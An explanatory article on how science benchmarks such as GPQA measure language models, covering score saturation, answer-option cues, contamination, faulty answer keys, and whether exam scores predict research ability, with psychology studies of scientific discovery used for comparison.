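# Testing scientific reasoning in large language models: isolated knowledge questions and iterative research benchmarks

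## Science question benchmarks and the steps of scientific inquiry

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text or reply to one. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual science benchmark is a set of exam questions, each with one correct answer. In research, by contrast, someone forms a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, reads the result and often has to give the hypothesis up. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good exam score suggests that a model could do this. In response, several groups have built iterative benchmarks, in which the model acts, receives results that depend on its action, and can act again before it answers.

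### How a question benchmark works

The best-known example is GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Doctoral-level experts wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that the questions are meant to be hard even with web search. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models on many tests, experts in the relevant field answer 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside it answer only 34% correctly even with web access. These scores serve as the human baseline for judging a model's score. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

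Most published results come from GPQA Diamond, a subset containing the 198 hardest questions. Sources differ on expert accuracy. The usual figure for GPQA as a whole is 65%, but Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a public collection of test code, lists an expert baseline of 69.7% alongside its Diamond results.

Scoring is automated. The prompt contains the question, its options, and an instruction to answer with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. A short program extracts the letter and compares it with the stored one, and the score is the share of matches. Nobody grades the model's reasoning, and there is no partial credit. The research group Epoch AI gives no credit for a correct choice in the wrong format, so a model that formats its answers badly can score below chance.

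Short-answer questions prevent lucky guesses by removing the options, but the scorer then has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A program can often do this for numbers and formulas. For other answers, testers tend to use another language model, such as the "equality checker" described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods. Either way, the question must have an answer short enough to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges that questions that are easier to check are often less open-ended.

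MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam also come up very often. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is an older and easier multiple-choice test across 57 school, university and professional subjects. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and was meant to be the last closed-ended academic test that models would need. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its ranking with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of these questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

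GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, and two years later OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2. By October 2026 the best result listed by Artificial Analysis was 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra, which answered all but about seven of the 198 questions correctly. Developers often report these scores for their own models, but when Epoch AI reran a group of leading models, it found no significant difference from the developers' figures. For GPT-5 the two scores were 85.7% and 84.5%.

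Test settings can affect a score more than who runs the test. In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-5, in a run that took about two minutes. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. GPT-5.1 probably scored low because the run allowed little reasoning, which is a reason to distrust any score reported without its settings.

GPQA is now saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.5 percentage points for a score of 95% on 198 questions. On the leaderboard in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from Vals AI, another independent tester, the top eleven models score between 93.2% and 95.5%. Their order could easily change on a fresh set of questions, and some of the remaining "errors" may be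 faults in the answer key. Vals AI has archived the test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated".

### What makes a question decontextualised

The phrase "scientific reasoning evaluation" is easiest to examine through a sample question. Inspect Evals gives this example from GPQA: Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would allow an observer to resolve them clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts?

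The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived state therefore has a width of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and the longer-lived one a tenth of that. To tell the two states apart, the gap between their energies has to be larger than the larger width. Three of the options are far too small, so the answer must be the fourth, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, which is about 150 times the larger width.

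This is a real piece of physics, and someone who has only memorised definitions may well fail it. It is also a decontextualised question, which has four marks:

- It stands alone. The solver need not know which atom or molecule has these states, or why anyone would want to tell them apart.
- It supplies all the information needed about the case. Whatever is missing, such as the value of ħ, is in any textbook.
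- It has one stored answer, settled before the model sees the question.
- It allows no second move. Once the model has given its letter the exchange is over, and nothing it wrote could have brought it a new fact.

A spectroscopist looking at a blurred peak, by contrast, has not been told that there are two states. The peak might be one broad state, two close ones, or a fault in the instrument, and the lifetimes are unknown until somebody measures them. The spectroscopist might cool the sample or change the instrument, then use the result to decide what to try next. This work will probably include the calculation with ħ/τ, perhaps as a five-minute step in a week of research.

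Test writers choose the four marks deliberately, because these make a test cheap to run, easy to repeat and hard to dispute. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of expert questions, requires two of them in its short-answer items: the question must provide everything needed for the final answer, and the answer must be a single expression or a short phrase. Even questions about experiments can follow these rules. In one sample biology question, someone has already treated human cells with one drug, then with two, and reported the bands that appeared on a gel each time. The solver only has to name the process that explains the difference, not choose the drugs or decide to add the second.

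### What scientific reasoning consists of

Psychologists were studying these other parts of scientific inquiry long before language models existed, using small puzzles that a person could finish in an hour. Peter Wason published the most famous one in 1960. The experimenter tells the participant that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule and asks for the rule. The participant may propose as many other triples as they like, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. The participant announces the rule when they feel confident.

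Most people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", try 8-10-12, 20-22-24 or 1-3-5, and are told each one fits. After a few tries they announce their rule, which is wrong because the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of Wason's 29 students announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

The participant's mistake is in the choice of triples. Every triple that goes up by two is also increasing, so a participant who proposes only such triples will hear "yes" whichever of the two rules is true. Proposing 1-2-3 would show that the guess is wrong, because the triple fits the actual rule without going up by two.

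Wason interpreted this as a failure to try to prove oneself wrong. But in 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, because it exposes any guess that is too broad. If the real rule had been "three even numbers in a row", the triple 1-3-5 would have drawn a "no" and shown the guess to be wrong. The policy fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the real rule. A good scientist would have to find out whether a guess is too narrow, and the only way to do so is to test a case that the guess rules out.

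Number triples, however, are rather arbitrary experiments, with no underlying mechanism to discover. In 1988 the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar published a study using BigTrak, a toy robot tank with a keypad, which is closer to an object of research. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, describe the set-up. Twenty university students learned to program the tank to roll, turn, pause and fire its cannon. The experimenter then pointed out a key marked RPT, said that it took a number, and asked them to find out how it worked. The students had to state a hypothesis before their first try, and they thought aloud throughout. Klahr (1994), in *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, adds that nobody told the participants whether they were right, so they had to decide for themselves when to stop.

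The key makes the robot repeat the last N instructions once. None of the 20 students began with that idea, and 17 assumed that N was the number of times to repeat something, since numbers worked that way on the other keys. Nineteen eventually reached the right answer, after about 20 minutes and 18 programs on average.

One of the quickest, recorded as ML, first thought that the key repeated the whole program N times and predicted that the robot would roll forward six units, but it rolled four. ML then thought that only the last step was repeated, and the next program ran as expected. In the program after that, ML's rule predicted a longer turn, but the robot ran a whole two-step sequence twice. ML found this "strange" and ran the program again. After four distinct experiments, ML stopped treating N as the number of repetitions and realized that it selected which instructions to repeat.

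Klahr and Dunbar describe what ML was doing as a search through two spaces. The hypothesis space contains the explanations being considered, in this case the possible rules for the key. The experiment space contains the observations or interventions that could be made, in this case all the programs someone could type. Evaluating evidence, their term for comparing predictions with results, links the two spaces. Some regions of the experiment space are nearly useless. The table shows this for two of their sample programs, giving what the robot would do after running each program and reaching the repeat key.

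| Rule for the repeat key with number N | "Forward 1, repeat 1" | "Forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, repeat 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the whole program N times | forward | forward, fire, turn, forward, fire, turn |
| Repeats the last instruction N times | forward | turn, turn |
| Repeats the whole program once | forward | forward, fire, turn |
| Repeats the last N instructions once (correct) | forward | fire, turn |

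The longer program gives a different result for each of these rules, while the short one, which looks like the natural place to begin, gives the same result for all of them.

People moved between the two spaces in different ways. Dunbar and Klahr classed seven of the students as "Theorists", who worked out from their failures that N could not be a counter and thought of the alternative before running the program that clearly shows it. The other 13 were "Experimenters", who ran out of ideas and began varying programs without a stated hypothesis. They ran about six of these on average before getting an informative result. Klahr argues that gathering data without a clear theory is an essential part of discovery. A test that required a hypothesis before every experiment would penalize this approach.

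Twenty-two children between eight and eleven tried the same puzzle. Two solved it, but 14 said they were certain they had. The children spent about as much time and effort as the adults, but they proposed different hypotheses, rarely gave up the idea of a counter, and did not check new guesses against results they had already seen. In later work that Klahr summarises, prior belief also had a large effect. When the true rule had seemed implausible beforehand, 56% of adults and 13% of children found it.

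These findings are about people and toys, and the psychologists themselves thought two spaces were too few. In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Schunn and Klahr (1995) added a space of ways to represent data and a space of experimental paradigms, because a discovery often depends on a new kind of graph or experiment. Klahr also listed instruments, the communication of results, collaboration and motivation among the things the model leaves out.

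The education researchers Clark Chinn and Betina Malhotra made a similar criticism of school science in 2002. They observed that in the typical classroom experiment, pupils are given the question, the variables and the procedure, change one thing, and watch for one obvious effect. Working scientists usually have to find their own question and invent their own measures. They also consider whether their apparatus produced a false result, and they weigh their findings against other studies, some of which contradict them. Pupils can therefore spend a lesson handling equipment while practising little of the reasoning that research needs. Part of this criticism also applies to BigTrak, where the experimenter supplies the question and the robot never malfunctions, and to many of the simulated laboratories in which researchers now test language models. Letting a model act removes one of the four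 marks of a decontextualised question but may leave the others largely in place.

Papers on language models have also divided inquiry into steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) takes its steps from the philosopher Charles Peirce: abduction produces a hypothesis that would explain the observations, deduction derives what else should be true if the hypothesis holds, and induction checks those consequences and adjusts confidence. He and Chen find that work on reasoning in language models has dealt almost exclusively with deduction. The GPQA question about energy levels also tests deduction, since the solver applies a general law to a particular case. Peirce's scheme has no separate step for choosing the experiment, which the BigTrak study suggests is half the work of inquiry. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025)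 comes closer to including that step, with a cycle of deliberation, conception, action and perception. Its benchmark, SGI-Bench, tests these through literature research, idea generation, computational and laboratory experiments, and reasoning about experimental results.

### Agents, environments and traces

A model needs a way to act in order to take this kind of test. An agent is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and receive their output. The scaffold is the software around the model that formats the prompts, passes along each tool call and keeps the history. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, which may be a simulator, a dataset or a real laboratory.

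Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks written by specialists, is a current example. The agent works at a computer's command line, where it can run an analysis, read the output and try again. The finished work then passes or fails a set of automatic tests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, it gave this benchmark the largest share of the science category and filed HLE-Diamond under "General". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on HLE-Diamond. This difference is only weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities, and an agent's result depends on both its model and its scaffold.

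Such a run also produces a reasoning trace, the written record of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations during a task. The trace resembles the transcripts Dunbar and Klahr made of students talking through the BigTrak problem. Those transcripts let them see that ML's second hypothesis had survived a test too weak to refute it, which the final answer alone would not have revealed.

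## The argument that isolated questions do not measure scientific reasoning

A right answer can come from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a remembered fact, and all three receive the same score. Psychologists met this problem early because they often test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. They can't check these tests against a known value, as they could check a bathroom scale against a known weight. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that such tests have to be validated indirectly. A test's designers state what the trait is and predict how people with more of it will behave in other situations, then find out whether high scorers behave that way. Cronbach and Meehl used the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

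Samuel Messick described two standard threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a driving test does if nobody has to drive at night. The score may also depend on something other than that ability, as when a physics exam in convoluted English ranks candidates partly by their English.

Designers of language-model benchmarks have paid these threats uneven attention. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and a designer's suggestion that the test captured what users want could count as evidence. Sixteen percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results,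 and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

One of their examples is AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, and a weakness there can go unnoticed.

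Critics of science benchmarks think the gap there is much wider. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, write that even perfect mastery of decontextualised questions "does not guarantee readiness to discovery", just as straight A's in coursework do not make a great researcher. Spelled out, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Research requires choosing evidence and revising beliefs, and a one-shot question leaves no room for either.
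2. A model can answer many items by recall, by cues in the answer options, or because the items were in its training data.
3. Some of the stored answers are wrong.
4. So a high score does not license a claim about research ability.

### What a single question leaves out

One objection to the first premise is that a question can test the choice of evidence. A test writer could list the four rival rules for the BigTrak repeat key and ask which of four programs would tell the rules apart. Current models also reason at length before answering, and in doing so they often try an approach, run into a contradiction and start again.

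Such a question would test something worthwhile, but it would give away most of the solution. Dunbar and Klahr's students had to think of the correct rule themselves, and a solver who reads it in a list skips that step. A contradiction in a model's own derivation also differs from a surprising result, because the contradiction means the model made a mistake, while a surprising result can occur when every step was sound but the model was wrong about the world. The model then has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, doubt the instrument or give up the hypothesis, and a one-shot question does not show which it would choose.

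I think the premise is true as a description, then, but it proves less than critics sometimes suggest.

Leaving part of an ability out of a test is a problem only if that part varies independently of the part tested. An optician's chart has no faces, road signs or moving cars, but a person's results on it still predict a good deal about how well they will see those things.

### Right answers without the reasoning

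The second premise is easiest to assess with some arithmetic. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

A model that can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions without guessing, and picks at random on the rest, scores on average 0.60 + 0.40 × ¼, or 70%. If it can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × ½, or 80%. The scores of two models that can answer the same number of questions without guessing can therefore differ by ten points, although ruling out an option may itself take some knowledge.

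The formula can also be used to estimate how many answers a model knew from its score. If GPT-4 guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, its 39% on GPQA means it knew about 19% of the answers. Under the same assumption, a model that scores 96% knew about 95%, or 92% if it could always rule out two options before guessing. Guessing raises a weak model's score much more than a strong one's, which it barely changes, so it cannot explain the GPQA scores of 2026.

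Cues in the answer options are a more serious worry. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three datasets but withheld the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this. The models appeared to compare the options with one another, and they could sometimes infer the missing question, which is impressive but not what the test writers intended to measure.

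Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the answer from the options alone, then tested it on items they had kept out of its training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
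| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, which should make guesses less likely to succeed. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the right ones in ways that a small model can learn. Qwen3-4B could identify the answers to about 34% of MMLU-Pro's items without seeing the questions, compared with 19% for MMLU, after correcting for lucky guesses with the formula above. GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such cues, but SuperGPQA, an expansion made with the help of language models, seems to have reintroduced them.

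Other models do not necessarily use a cue that a specially trained model can find. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely on the answer options even when they are given the question. None of the 12 models they tested showed this reliance. This result is the best objection to this part of the premise, and it suggests that cues have had little effect on which models lead the rankings.

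Options also help because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve hard mathematics problems with and without options, and agreement between the two sets of marks was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In most of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that multiple choice raised accuracy on news questions by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Weaker models gained more, as the guessing formula predicts.

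A tester can easily remove these cues by hiding the options, letting the model write its answer, and having a second model compare it with the stored answer. On the mathematics problems, even a very small model made this comparison almost perfectly. The cues come from the multiple-choice format, so isolated questions that require a written answer do not have them.

Recall is harder to remove, because a model can produce a written answer from memory as easily as a multiple-choice letter. Scientists rely on memory too, but a test of reasoning should measure something besides knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for a separate reasoning ability in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning benchmarks measure such an ability, their rankings of the models should agree more with each other than with the rankings from knowledge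 benchmarks. But the rankings agreed about as well between the two groups as within them. On individual items, a statistical model that gave each language model one ability score predicted right and wrong answers nearly as well as one that gave each two.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. They found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, which is a measured example of Messick's second threat. Some newer tests use invented facts or laws so that models can't answer from memory.

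Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, lets a model answer from memory a question meant to test reasoning. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists memorised test items among the reasons scores mislead, and cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted performance drastically. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept some of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* private because of the risk of contamination. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably seen the public ones before.

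Some evidence suggests that contamination changes the order of models very little. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a price index for AI that uses benchmark scores to rank models. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination left that ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. This supports using the scores to decide which of two models is better. It gives less support for taking a score of 95% to mean that a model can reason through unfamiliar physics, because contamination could raise every model's score without changing their order.

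### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam also provides the best-documented case of faulty answers. Contributors submitted questions, and human reviewers saw only those that leading models got wrong. This filter favors questions with wrong stored answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 30 of 1,000 submissions had wrong stored answers and models solved four-fifths of the sound ones, about 194 sound questions would pass the filter, along with nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. The error rate would rise from 3% to about 13%.

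In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for biology, used human review and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

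One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The stored answer was oganesson. Physicists had made at most a few atoms of it by then, each lasting about a millisecond. Theory predicts that in bulk it would be a fairly reactive solid, so it is doubtful that it counts as a noble gas.

The exam's organisers accepted part of the criticism. In their own follow-up, experts disagreed with roughly 18% of the stored answers in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public questions. The organisers also announced a version they would keep revising. Some of the difference between 18% and 29% may be a matter of judgement, because "misleading" covers answers that hold only under assumptions the question does not state.

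Either figure is bad for a test of expert knowledge, but it gives little support to the critics' conclusion. If 29% of the answers are wrong, a chemist who got every question right would score about 71%. Faulty answer keys lower the scores of able models, so they are a reason to distrust low scores and small differences near the top. They cast doubt on a high score only when it exceeds what that chemist would get, because the model has then probably learned the key's errors along with its correct answers.

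### How much a high score can support

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows a rule from educational testing theory that more abstract and complex inferences from a score need stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond is direct evidence that the model can answer those 198 questions. With a few modest assumptions about contamination and cues, it is also good evidence that the model would do well on other expert exams. To conclude that the model can plan a study and interpret the results, one also needs evidence linking performance on exams to performance on studies.

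The critics claim that this evidence is missing, and current models could still be very good at research. Someone could therefore accept every complaint about the questions and still reject the conclusion by showing that scores on them are connected to research ability.

### The general-factor objection

A test can predict performance on tasks it does not resemble. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that Charles Spearman described in 1904 and attributed to a general factor, *g*. As Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, *g* strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment, although few jobs involve tasks like completing number series. If language models have a similar general factor, a model's exam score could predict its research ability well even though the exam involves no research.

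To look for such a factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first component. When *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at about *r*, the first component accounts for roughly (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of that variation. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, so the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found. A large first component therefore just means that the benchmarks rank the models similarly.

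Language models that score well on one benchmark strongly tend to score well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that a single general factor explains more of the variance in models' scores than the 40 to 50% it usually explains in people's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with newer models, as did Krakauer and Zhu. The last column of the table gives the general factor's share of the variance with the overall upward trend in scores over time removed.

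| Study | Models and benchmarks | Share held by the first factor | Share without the release-date trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 74.5% | 59.6% |

(Zhu's shares are of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, the others of all the variance.)

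Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used these correlations to place models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, even when the models had not taken the same tests. The index Epoch AI now publishes covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

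Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) found that GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in the general component of benchmark scores. By this measure, the multiple-choice exam that critics single out was the best indicator of how well a model did on everything else, including tasks in which models act over many steps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) likewise reports a strong correlation between AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, shows a similar but noisier pattern.

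Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from Zhu's study, which hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the rest. For four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tool use, a simple average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models. A defender of exam questions can reasonably say that the questions should be judged by what their scores predict, and that critics have described only what the questions look like.

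Two details weaken the case as it applies to research. The eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the prediction for one test of tool use was based partly on scores from another. Most of the evidence for a general factor also comes from single exchanges. Desai and colleagues, for instance, excluded every task with more than one turn to save computing time. A factor extracted from exam scores shows that those scores correlate with one another, but performance on research could still be an exception.

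### Models of different strength and models of similar strength

When models span several years of progress, scores on two benchmarks can correlate because newer models do better on both. Such a correlation doesn't show that one benchmark can predict which of several models from the same period will do better on the other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among primary-school children because both increase with age, but it wouldn't help a teacher find the best reader among thirty eight-year-olds.

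The correlation between exam and research scores can depend heavily on how much the models being compared differ in general strength. Suppose that a model's exam score is its general strength plus a separate exam skill, and its research score is the same general strength plus a separate research skill. If all three are independent, each separate skill has a standard deviation of 1, and general strength has a standard deviation of *s*, then the correlation between the two scores is *s*²/(*s*² + 1). For models ranging from weak old ones to the latest, *s* might be 3, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among leading models released in the same few months, *s* might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of only 0.2, even though the two tests are related in the same way in both cases.

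Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Its results cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Zhu found that release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in the economic benchmarks. Kearns found that, in a large collection of openly available models, the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after accounting for model size.

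The last column of the table above shows that much of the general factor remains after these adjustments. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be zero. Zhu also points out that removing the date trend removes real progress, because later models had better data and training.

There is little direct evidence about models of similar strength. When Krakauer analysed each period separately, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, far too few to support a conclusion. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares accuracy on single benchmarks with a broader estimate of capability. For 20 models within a narrow band of ability, accuracy on chess puzzles correlated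 with that estimate at only 0.21. This suggests that a single benchmark can be a poor guide to capability, but three of the five benchmarks examined in this way agreed well with the broader estimate on the paper's main measure.

The objection would have much stronger support if exam scores predicted research performance among models of similar strength. Because models generally improve over time, the two can correlate highly across generations without any particular link between them. General improvement could not explain why, of two models released in the same month with the same overall ability, the one with the higher GPQA score also designed better experiments. Laboratories also have to compare similar models when choosing one, and GPQA Diamond is of little use for this because it is now saturated. Song and colleagues did compare current models' scores on research questions with their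 results on whole projects, though for a small number of projects.

Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and research scores would not show how well any model does research. If every model's research score were cut in half, the correlation would not change. A correlation can support the claim that a model with a higher exam score is probably the better researcher, but not that it is a good one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related point about Epoch AI's index: a tendency to score well across benchmarks is related to capability but is not the same thing, and equal increases in the index do not necessarily mean equal increases in ability.

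How far the general factor will extend to research probably depends on why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Exam results would reliably indicate research ability in a deep world, but in a contingent world they would do so only as long as developers put comparable effort into research skills.

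Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data. This component separates models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models cluster at the agentic end, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not put much weight on it. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual still follow the general factor. Iterative research tasks could serve as that test if developers have not already trained their models on similar ones.

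## Separating what a model knows from how it reasons

Most science questions require both facts and inference, so a wrong answer does not show which was missing. Desai and colleagues found almost no evidence of a separate reasoning ability in benchmark scores, perhaps because ordinary questions require both knowledge and reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues estimate the two abilities statistically from agents' results. Other researchers supply the relevant knowledge, make it misleading or make it useless, and then measure how the score changes.

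### Supplying the facts

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SciREAS, a suite of 15,567 questions drawn from parts of ten public benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The researchers chose parts that seemed to need both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, but some questions still required little more than recalling a fact.

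SciREAS-Pro is a subset of 1,260 harder questions, chosen by running two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on every question in the full suite with a low and a high limit on reasoning. A model has the same stored facts in both runs, so a question that it fails on the low setting and solves on the high one probably needs reasoning. The subset contains the questions for which this happened with at least one of the two models. GPT-5 gained 3 points from the higher setting on the full suite and 12 points on SciREAS-Pro. The sorting is imperfect, since a longer run also gives a model more time to recall facts.

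The knowledge probe, called KRUX, has three steps:

1. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts the general facts from that reasoning, as self-contained statements that neither mention the question nor give away the answer.
3. A weaker model receives these facts along with the question.

If the weaker model now succeeds, it either lacked the facts or had failed to recall them. If it still fails, the problem is more likely its reasoning. One question in a talk by Li and colleagues is why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply needs a variable voltage. One extracted fact is that induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. The model still has to work out that a fixed voltage would make this ratio too high at low frequencies and saturate the motor's iron core.

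The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and now old. Li and colleagues also trained versions of them on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which contain a lot of reasoning and hardly any science. As a control, they gave each model facts extracted from its own reasoning.

| Model | GPQA score with its own facts | GPQA score with DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
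| Qwen trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama trained on mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% |

Adding facts from DeepSeek-R1 to the prompt raised scores by 13 to 18 points. The original Qwen scored higher with these facts than any of its reasoning-trained versions did without them (the best scored 41.6%). The mathematics training added five to seven points without the facts and six to ten with them. Its benefit did not shrink when the prompt contained the facts, though it should have if the training helped only by bringing the right facts to mind. This is some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are partly separable.

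However, the training also improved recall. In a quiz on the facts that the mathematics-trained Qwen had used on a sample of MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen scored 82.5% and the trained version 81.5%. Yet the original's score on the sample rose from 59.0% to 63.7% when its prompt contained the trained version's facts instead of its own. The original could recall most of these facts when quizzed on them, but had not recalled them when it needed them to answer the sample questions.

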